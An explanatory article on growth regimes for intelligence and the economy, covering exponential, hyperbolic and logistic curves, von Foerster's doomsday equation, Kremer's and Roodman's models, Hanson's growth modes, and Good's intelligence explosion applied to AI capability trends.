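# Growth regimes of intelligence: one singularity, repeated jumps or plateaus

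## Growth rates, doubling times and the shapes a growth curve can take

A growth regime is the pattern by which a quantity rises over time. Researchers have proposed several regimes for the growth of intelligence, a word that in this literature covers the abilities of single minds, whole civilisations and AI systems. The proposals include a single accelerating curve, long stretches of steady growth separated by sudden jumps, and bursts of growth that each run out. These regimes fit nearly the same past but imply very different futures. Under some, AI capability in a few decades is an extension of today's trend, while under others the trend line has already gone to infinity by then. Much of the mathematics comes from studies of human population and economic output, and since the 1980s computer scientists have applied it to machines that design better machines.

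### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises per unit of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the growth rate is constant, so is the doubling time, which is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. At 3% a year, a quantity doubles in about 23 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

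Growth at a constant rate is exponential, whether it is fast or slow, so exponential trends can have very different doubling times. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. Growth is super-exponential if its rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. World output over the very long run looks super-exponential, and Roodman thinks its earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

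### One equation, several shapes

Most of the models start from a single differential equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

$A$ is the quantity, $dA/dt$ is its growth per unit of time, and $k$ is a positive constant that sets the pace. The returns exponent $r$ describes how strongly the growth of $A$ depends on its present size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the equation for AI systems that help to build their successors. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), applies it to GWP and writes the exponent as $1 + B$, so $B = r - 1$.

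Divide both sides by $A$ and the left side becomes the growth rate, $g$:

$$g = kA^{r-1}$$

Everything now turns on whether $r - 1$ is negative, zero or positive.

When $r$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $A$ gets bigger. At $r = 0$, $A$ rises in a straight line, and at $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$ it rises with the square of time. $A$ can still reach any size, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

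When $r = 1$, the growth rate is $k$ at every size, so $A$ grows exponentially as $A(t) = A_0e^{kt}$, where $A_0$ is the starting value.

With $r$ above 1, the growth rate climbs as $A$ climbs. The solution is

$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{-(r-1)} - (r-1)kt\right)^{-1/(r-1)}$$

and at some finite date the bracket shrinks to zero, which sends $A$ to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth.

The date is easy to find. Take the reciprocal of the growth rate, $1/g$, which is a length of time (33 years when $g$ is 3% a year). Differentiating it gives

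$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{g}\right) = -(r-1)$$

So $1/g$ falls in a straight line, losing $r - 1$ years with every year that passes. When it hits zero the growth rate is infinite. The time left is therefore

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g_0}$$

with $g_0$ the current growth rate. The formula needs only two numbers, but it is very sensitive to one of them. A quantity that grows 3% a year today diverges in 33 years if $r$ is 2, in 67 years if $r$ is 1.5, and in 333 years if $r$ is 1.1.

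Any $r$ above 1, however slightly, leads to infinity in the end, and any $r$ below 1 leads to growth that keeps slowing. Economists call the exponential case a knife-edge for this reason, since it needs $r$ to be exactly 1. (Growth faster than exponential that never diverges has no place in this equation, though other equations produce it.)

### Two curves that start at 3%

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 3% a year, compounded continuously. One has $r = 1$ and the other has $r = 2$.

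| Year | Value, r = 1 | Value, r = 2 | Growth rate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| 30 | 2.46 | 10 | 30% |
| 33⅓ | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

After a decade the two values are 6% apart. The hyperbolic curve takes almost 17 years to double the first time, about 8 the second and 4 the third. The first doubling therefore takes half the available time, and nearly all the growth comes near the end.

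This early similarity is the central difficulty of the subject, because real measurements have errors much larger than 6%. METR's upper bound for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, even after a revision narrowed the range. An error of that size on a single reading would hide the difference between the two curves until about year 27, though a long series of readings would reveal it sooner. Growth rates separate sooner than levels (4.3% against 3% after ten years), but they are noisier, as Hanson found when he plotted them for world output, because they are calculated from differences between neighbouring readings.

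### Ceilings, plateaus and steady growth

Neither curve in the table ever stops. Real growth usually does, and the standard way to model this is the logistic curve, which takes the exponential equation and adds a brake:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the ceiling on $A$. While $A$ is far below $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly gain peaks at the inflection point, when $A$ reaches half of $K$, and then shrinks as $A$ approaches $K$. Any curve that speeds up, slows down and levels off is an S-curve. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives one reason to expect knowledge to follow such a curve. If nature holds only a finite stock of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones get harder to find.

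A third quantity also starts at 1 and initially grows 3% a year, but it has a ceiling of 10. After 10, 20 and 30 years it reaches 1.34, 1.78 and 2.32, compared with 1.35, 1.82 and 2.46 for the exponential. After 30 years, the two differ by only 6%, and the inflection point is still more than three decades away.

Both an exponential and an S-curve fit the existing data on AI time horizons well. METR fitted an exponential to the horizons of leading models and got a very close fit. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, then fitted an S-curve to the same 15 models. Its average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's, but that comparison favours the S-curve. METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives old and new models equal weight, while the S-curve fit minimises errors in the raw horizon, where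 the few newest models dominate. Ge and colleagues concede that the two fits are not directly comparable. They draw the more modest conclusion that data of this kind cannot by themselves rule out either shape, which seems right.

A plateau, meaning a period of little or no growth, is easy to confuse with steady growth, because "growth has levelled off" can mean either that a quantity has stopped rising or that its growth rate has. Over a century, steady growth of 3% a year multiplies a quantity by about 20, while a plateau leaves it roughly unchanged. World population currently fits neither description. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when Roodman was writing, but the number of people has kept rising.

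Hyperbolic growth can also run into a ceiling. Ord points out that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola might describe almost the whole climb and fail only near the top. Growth would reach the same height as it would along an exponential, but sooner. So although hardly anyone disputes that some ultimate limit exists, its existence does little to settle which curve growth follows on the way there.

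### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a model's growth curve has a singularity if it goes to infinity at a finite date. Futurists use the word more broadly. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into use for technology in 1983. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a loose sense that covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, and a very strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses a middle sense, in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

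Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity". In one, it is the inflection point of a logistic curve, the moment when growth starts to slow, which is close to the opposite of divergence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that writers were mixing three schools of thought whose strong claims contradict one another. For instance, if technology follows smooth curves that allow precise forecasts, the future after superhuman intelligence cannot also be absolutely unpredictable. The confusion has lasted, and *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), remarks in a footnote that people now commonly say "Singularity" for any rapid AI take-off, even when the equations describing it contain no mathematical singularity.

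The mix-up leads to bad arguments from both critics and enthusiasts. Critics dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite, but Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects the measured quantity to reach infinity. Ord follows physicists in treating a singularity as a sign that the model must break down before the predicted date and that something outside it must take over. Enthusiasts make the mistake of announcing a singularity when they see very fast growth, which can also be exponential or the middle of an S-curve.

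### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known reason to expect acceleration from AI in particular comes from the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, so that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

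Chalmers explains why the process repeats. If people built the first such machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then it can build a machine better than itself, and so can each successor. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. Most writers now include cases where humans still do much of the work. Forecasters commonly use Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use it in the headline of a November 2026 post, where they expect the explosion in 2027.

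If the argument works, it shows that machines will become more and more intelligent, but not how large each step will be or how long it will take, and the shape of the curve depends on both. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, intelligence keeps rising but never passes a fixed ceiling. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered a different case, in which machines do the research that doubles computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, so either could happen without the other. Its doubling times are the same as those of the $r = 2$ curve in the table. An intelligence explosion in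 Good's sense could therefore diverge, level off far above human level, or follow many paths in between.

### What stands in for intelligence

All of this requires a quantity to use for $A$, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chalmers assumes one for convenience when he sets out Good's argument. Anyone fitting curves to data has to use a proxy.

Population has a very long record, and Hanson explains why it can indicate ability. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so a better tool or crop led to more people instead of richer ones, and population tracked ability. In the last century or so wealth has grown faster than population, and the link has weakened. That is a reason to use GWP, which Roodman also prefers because he thinks economic output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. The two series are not fully independent, though. Roodman's GWP figure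 for 10,000 BCE, 1.6 billion dollars, is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars each. Before about 1800 a fit to GWP is largely a fit to population, so agreement between the two should not count as independent confirmation.

Hanson uses brain size to extend the record to before humans existed. He includes it because an economy could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, but he grants that brain size does not translate directly into world output.

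For AI, test scores stand in for intelligence. The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to the shape of growth because it has to flatten as it nears 100. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem. It estimates how long human experts need for each task, fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to task length, and reports the task length at which the AI has a given chance of success, usually 50%. The fitted curve is logistic, but this doesn't imply logistic growth over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead combines many benchmarks into a single score. On both measures, the shape of growth still depends partly on the choice of scale, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line, and a test's designers choose whether to report the quantity or its logarithm.

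### Four candidate curves

The simplest candidate is a single hyperbolic curve through all of history, with $r$ above 1, that diverges at a finite date. Hanson instead divides the past into growth modes, long periods such as farming or industry that each have a roughly constant growth rate. Growth jumps to a much faster rate between one mode and the next. A third view treats progress as a series of S-curves, in which every burst ends in a plateau and growth resumes only if a new breakthrough starts another burst. The demographer Ronald Lee, and later Ord, described growth whose rate rises without limit while the quantity stays finite at every date.

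## The case for one accelerating curve that heads to infinity

The single accelerating curve became famous through *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted an equation to nearly two thousand years of world population. If the equation had continued to hold, the population would have become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Animals compete for food, predators find them more easily, and the population settles at a ceiling, as fruit flies do in milk bottles and bacteria do in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people were different because they communicate. Communication lets them form coalitions, and a population that cooperates closely enough resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is a stronger player, so its growth rate should rise with its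 numbers. They made the growth rate of the population $N$ proportional to a power of $N$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1/m}$$

This is the equation from the previous section with $r = 1 + 1/m$, and its solution is

$$N = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^m}$$

where $t^*$ is the date of the singularity. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after throwing out estimates that seemed to copy one another. The exponent $m$ came out at 0.990, so $r$ was about 2.01. The constant $C$ was about 179 billion, and the typical gap between curve and data was 7%.

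Because $m$ is so close to 1, population multiplied by the number of years left is always about 180 billion, so each doubling uses up half of the remaining time.

The easiest way to see such a curve is to plot $1/N$ instead of $N$. With $m = 1$,

$$\frac{1}{N} = \frac{t^* - t}{C}$$

which is a straight line that slopes down and hits zero at $t^*$. Exponential growth, drawn the same way, sags towards zero without ever getting there, and a population that has stopped growing gives a flat line. The 1960 paper used a different plot, with logarithms on both axes and time measured backwards from doomsday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that this is a good way to find the exponent but a poor way to find the date, since the date has to go in before anyone can draw the axes. On the $1/N$ plot anyone with a ruler can find it. Yakovenko's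 own line reaches zero in 2030, though the data points since 2000 bend away above it.

The fitted date in the 1960 paper was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The decimal falls in mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The serious argument behind the joke was that the curve had held through two millennia of plagues, wars and technological revolutions with only small deviations, which made it hard to dismiss as an accident of one period. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

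### What happened by 13 November 2026

World population was around 8.3 billion a month before the predicted doomsday, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula's figures had long been far too high. For the middle of 2023, it gives 54 billion people, when the real number was 8.06 billion. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the far end of the stated margin of error, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

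When population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, the doomsday formula predicted only 1.7%. The formula's rate then rose to 2.1% by 1980, 3% by 1994 and 14% by 2020, while the real rate fell. The early lead hid this problem for a long time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the theory still held for a quarter of a century after its central assumption had stopped being true. The curve lasted for about one doubling of the population after its publication.

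After that, the gap between predicted and actual population became very large. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the prediction, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Cohen says von Foerster went wrong by not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is a little unfair, because the 1960 paper ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues from this that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday. By Shendruk's account, the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The fall came largely from parents' own decisions instead of the taxes and laws that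 people were proposing at the time, and von Foerster and colleagues' equation included nothing that would cause it.

### From more people to more ideas

"Coalitions" is a vague explanation for such a precise curve. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built on the work of the demographer Ronald Lee to give a better one, which has three steps.

The first is about production. Output $Y$ depends on technology $A$ and on the number of people $P$, who work a fixed amount of land:

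$$Y = AP^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.

Next comes Malthus. For most of history, when people had more than they needed to survive, more of their children lived, and population rose until output per person was back at the subsistence level $\bar{y}$. Setting $Y/P = \bar{y}$ gives the population that a given technology can support:

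$$P = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people, none of them any richer.

The last step is about where technology comes from. Suppose that every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. An idea, unlike a plough, does not wear out or run short when others use it, so one invention can raise everybody's output. Twice as many people then means twice as many inventions and twice the rate of technological progress:

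$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cP$$

Population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, so

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}P^2$$

That is hyperbolic growth with $r = 2$. Von Foerster and colleagues had found $r = 2.01$ without this theory. Kremer fitted a more flexible version to population estimates going back a million years and got similar exponents. Roodman quotes two of Kremer's estimates of $B$, which equals $r - 1$, as 1.03 and 1.22.

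The model assumes that inventing gets no harder as technology advances. If it does get harder, the last equation needs an extra factor $A^{\phi}$, with $\phi$ negative, and the exponent drops from 2 to $r = 2 + \phi(1-\alpha)$. The curve still heads to infinity as long as $r$ stays above 1, which means the extra people must speed up invention by more than the extra difficulty slows it.

Kremer also looked for evidence outside the time series. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges and split humanity into groups that had almost no contact until Europeans began to cross the oceans. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger groups should have developed more advanced technology, and by around 1500 they had. The Old World, by far the most populous, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and farming, and then mainland Australia,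 whose people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than the mainlanders. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the people had died out.

Five groups would fall into a given order by chance once in 120 times, so the match is real support. But there are only five cases, and they differed in more than size. The bigger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would produce much the same ranking even if inventors played no part.

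### Output instead of people

Kremer's second step, in which higher output leads to more people, no longer holds. The modern version of the theory therefore models gross world product, and assumes that investing output raises later output. Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then add four units of each input instead of one. This triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold to 36, and another round would multiply output by 49.

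In the 1950s, Robert Solow and others built the standard growth models, in which technology and labour grow at fixed rates whatever the economy does. This assumption makes total growth steady rather than accelerating. Roodman shows that if every input responds to output, constant growth is possible only in special cases, and the usual result is explosion or decay. Holders of this view therefore think that acceleration follows from ordinary economics and that the steady growth of the last two centuries needs explaining.

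Roodman wanted to fit the accelerating equation to history, but thought that smooth curves were the wrong tool. A smooth curve treats the Black Death as an error in one measurement, after which the economy returns to its path. But a shock changes the level of output, and later growth depends on that level, so the effects accumulate. A model with random shocks also suits a record whose first two points are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. Roodman also hoped that including chance would make infinity only one of several possible outcomes.

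The equation borrows its mathematics from the pricing of financial options:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

Here $Y$ is GWP. The term with $s$ is reinvestment, which accelerates growth when $B$ is above zero. The term with $\delta$ is a constant rate of decay or growth, and in the fits to GWP it is a slow decay. The last term adds a random shock $dW$ at every instant, and $\sigma$ sets the shock's typical size. A computer can run the equation thousands of times from the same start and get a different history each time. Roodman plots twenty of these histories from 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not taken off by 5000 CE.

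Fitting the model to GWP since 10,000 BCE gives $B = 0.55$ (standard error 0.05), or $r = 1.55$ in the terms of the previous section. Starting from actual output in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. Even with randomness included, the chance that GWP never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$.

Roodman repeated the fit with other data and got similar answers for GWP:

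| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures, including guesses at Stone Age output, hardly matter, but the choice of proxy does. Projected population reaches infinity more than a century later than projected output, presumably because the population record includes the fall in birth rates. Even then, the equation treats the slowdown as a delay because it cannot represent a lasting change of direction.

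The figure of 1 in $10^{69}$ deserves little weight because it measures chance within the model and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong, which is what most doubters have in mind. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years had the same defect. Recent growth is already some evidence against the model. The power-law line that Roodman draws to 2047 implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. Using the actual rate in the formula for the time left, with $r$ at 1.55, moves the singularity to about 2068. The model fits two stretches of history badly, the industrial revolution and recent decades.

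This kind of model can also end in collapse. In a separate simulation without randomness, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as the economy uses it. At first the renewal helps, and take-off comes about a thousand years sooner. Then the exploding economy uses up the stock, and output falls to zero almost at once. The simulation is not a forecast, because Roodman chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to data, and the simulated people never change their behaviour as resources run out. But it shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without predicting infinite output. Roodman therefore draws a broader conclusion than "explosion by 2047", which is that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and can either explode or collapse.

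### If infinity is impossible

The obvious objection is that no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Exponential growth also passes every limit eventually, but this curve would do so by a finite date, and Solow joked that passing "any stated bound before Christmas" is quite another matter.

Nobody on this side of the argument claims that growth will literally become infinite, only that the curve holds over some range. Roodman traces the infinity to the use of calculus, which treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and with any delay the numbers become huge but remain finite. The energy that reaches the Earth from the sun sets another limit. The curve also fails in the distant past. When von Foerster and colleagues extended theirs backwards, it implied that the human race began with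 one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Along a hyperbola, output is proportional to the growth rate raised to the power $1/(r-1)$. If $r$ is 1.55, growth becomes ten times faster, say 37% a year instead of 3.7%, once output has risen 66-fold, or about six doublings. Growth that fast would make the world unrecognisable while output was still far from infinite, so the impossibility of infinite output is not reassuring by itself.

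The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot. If the curve holds only over a range, its forecasts depend on where that range ends, and a good fit to past data cannot show where that is. The population curve fit two thousand years of data but held for only one more doubling.

### Birth rates and the missing link

The second objection is that the feedback loop behind the acceleration has already stopped. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on schooling each one. This breaks the link in Kremer's chain between higher output and a larger population. As a society gets richer, its living standards now rise instead of its population, so the number of inventors no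 longer grows automatically.

Defenders of the curve accept this, and some build on it. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the slowdown as the cancellation of the singularity. Machines made up for some of the missing people, but society had lost its way of turning wealth into more researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could provide a new way, because money can buy computer programs that do research. Output would pay for AI researchers, the researchers would produce ideas, and the ideas would raise output. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

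In the models, AI would turn labour back into an input that responds to output, which is the condition under which Roodman finds steady growth to be unstable. In an example economy where output buys machines, education and labour as well as research, growth still tends to explode as ideas become harder to find, provided that $\phi$, the exponent for that growing difficulty, is above −9. Roodman derives a value of about −3 from a pessimistic study of American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. On those numbers, growth would still accelerate even if research became harder much faster than it has.

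All of this requires AI that can replace researchers, not merely assist them. If one essential part of the work still needs people, the number of people limits the loop again, and that number no longer grows with output. The proposed loop would also run through computers, whereas the long record of population and output comes from a loop that ran through human births. We therefore cannot tell from that record whether the new loop's exponent would be higher or lower than 1.55.

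Ray Solomonoff's calculation in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) is the purest case, since it leaves human numbers out altogether. It is the speed explosion described earlier, in which the researchers are programs running on the computers that they speed up, and its doubling times add up to

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times faster than at the start and only about a day and a half is left.

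The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each takes one and a half times as much as the last, the researchers are still twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before and the series adds up to eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes two years, and the result is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. The series also assumes that the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero, including any time spent building and testing physical machines.

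## The case for a series of jumps between steady growth rates

Historians often divide the human past into foraging, farming and industry, separated by revolutions. The economist Robin Hanson based his model of growth modes on this division. In his model, growth accelerates during a few transitions rather than throughout history, as it does in a hyperbolic model.

### Two million years of output

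Estimates of world output covered only the last century or two until the economic historian Brad De Long extended them back to one million BCE. He estimated output from population figures, using the fact that among people close to subsistence, income per head rises roughly linearly with the population's growth rate. According to the research funder Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

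De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE all came from a single forty-year-old source. Hanson replaced them with two population estimates from genetic studies, about ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. The resulting series had 54 data points, each expressed as the number of people that output at the time could have kept alive.

The genetic estimates almost entirely determine the first growth mode. Growing from ten thousand people to the four million of 10,000 BCE over two million years takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Three data points over that span are too few to show whether growth was steady, and the geneticists claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth. The relevant population may also have first appeared as late as about 200,000 BCE, which would reduce the doubling time to about 22,000 years.

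### How a small fast sector takes over

An economy's growth can accelerate for a long time even if each of its sectors grows at a steady rate. Suppose the old sector is worth 100 and grows 3% a year, while a new sector is worth 0.1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Old economy | New sector | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 116 | 3.2 | 5.6% |
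| 8 | 127 | 25.6 | 19% |
| 10 | 134 | 102 | 45% |
| 12 | 143 | 410 | 75% |
| 15 | 156 | 3,277 | 96% |

By year 5 the new sector has grown 32-fold and is still under 3% of the total, so anyone watching the total would barely have noticed it. It overtakes the old economy about five months after year 10. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their size:

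$$g = s\,g_{new} + (1-s)\,g_{old}$$

Here $s$ is the new sector's share. As $s$ goes from almost 0 to almost 1, $g$ rises from 3% towards 100% and then levels off.

During the changeover the total looks super-exponential, although neither part is. An economist who measured output and its growth rate in years 5 and 10 and fitted the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$ would get an $r$ of about 3.8 and predict infinite output in a little over a year. Output would actually rise by about half in that time.

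### Four exponentials, one of them unexplained

Hanson's first model of history adds up exponentials in the same way:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i c_i\,2^{t/T_i}$$

Each term has a size $c_i$ and a doubling time $T_i$, and the largest term at a given date mostly sets the growth rate. Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004, though it had far fewer adjustable parameters. Most of the remaining error in the four-term model came from ups and downs lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so growth within the farming era was steady only on average.

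The four terms double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of them correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year term, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious historical counterpart. Hanson suspected that it appeared only because the transition from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of the terms allows. Dropping the 58-year term made the fit visibly much worse.

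### Sharp and gradual transitions

Hanson therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a formula economists use when one input can partly stand in for another:

$$C(x,y) = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

The old mode is $x$, the new one is $y$, and the power $a$ controls how abrupt the change is. At $a = 1$ the formula is the plain sum. When $a$ is very large, it gives the larger of the two, and the growth rate switches at once. When $a$ is close to zero, the transition is slow. A model with three exponentials and two powers has eight adjustable numbers, the same as one with four exponentials, but its total squared error is 8.5% smaller.

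Differentiating the formula shows what $a$ does. Growth is again a weighted average of the two rates, but the weight on the new mode is now $y^a/(x^a + y^a)$. This weight follows a logistic curve over time, and it rises from 10% to 90% in

$$\frac{\ln 81}{a\,(g_y - g_x)} \text{ years}$$

where $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the growth rates of the old and new modes.

The table gives the CES results from Hanson's revision of May 2000, which a substantially newer version followed in October of that year.

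| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output during the mode | Power $a$ of the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

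The brain figure combines two fossil trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million.

None of these modes is a plateau, though people living in one might not have noticed any growth. In the farming mode, world output doubled every 909 years, so it rose by only about 2% in thirty years. Over the whole mode, it still grew nearly 200-fold.

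Farming's power of 2.4 means that its weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its own doubling times. Hanson attributes this to farming replacing hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, as better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better tools. Industry's power of 0.094 stretches the transition from farming to industry over roughly 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s.

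In this model, the date of 2020 for industry means that the economy is only halfway through the changeover to industrial growth. The familiar fifteen-year doubling time reflects that partial changeover, and the full industrial doubling time is about six years. In a passage that Econlib (2004) reproduces, Hanson describes the world as "slowly approaching" the faster rate. The fitted numbers imply growth of about 1.1% a year in 1800, 2.5% in 1900 and 4.9% in 2000, on the way to 11%. The preferred version of the steady-growth model therefore has no steady growth in the last two centuries, and for that period it looks a lot like the accelerating curve it was meant to replace.

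The fitted curve has also matched growth since 2000 poorly. It averages 5.2% a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to multiply world output by 2.7, but output only doubled. Growth had been around 6% a year in the mid-1960s, so it was falling when the model has it rising. Nineteen years is a small part of a 430-year transition, but nobody has yet observed a growth mode with a six-year doubling time for the world as a whole. The plain sum, whose industrial mode has a fifteen-year doubling time, is closer to recent experience, but it requires the unexplained fourth term.

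### Why the rate jumps

If faster growth is possible, we need to explain why the economy did not grow that fast before. Hanson starts by observing that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing activity changes the rest of the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match it.

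The simplest explanation for the long wait is that some ways of growing may be impossible until an economy is large enough, dense enough or technically advanced enough, just as a specialised trade needs enough customers to support it. In a variant of this explanation, each unit of economic activity has a small chance of leading to a faster mode of growth, so a bigger economy is more likely to find one in any given year. Under either explanation, a transition should come roughly when output reaches a certain size, and growth rates plotted against output should rise in steps.

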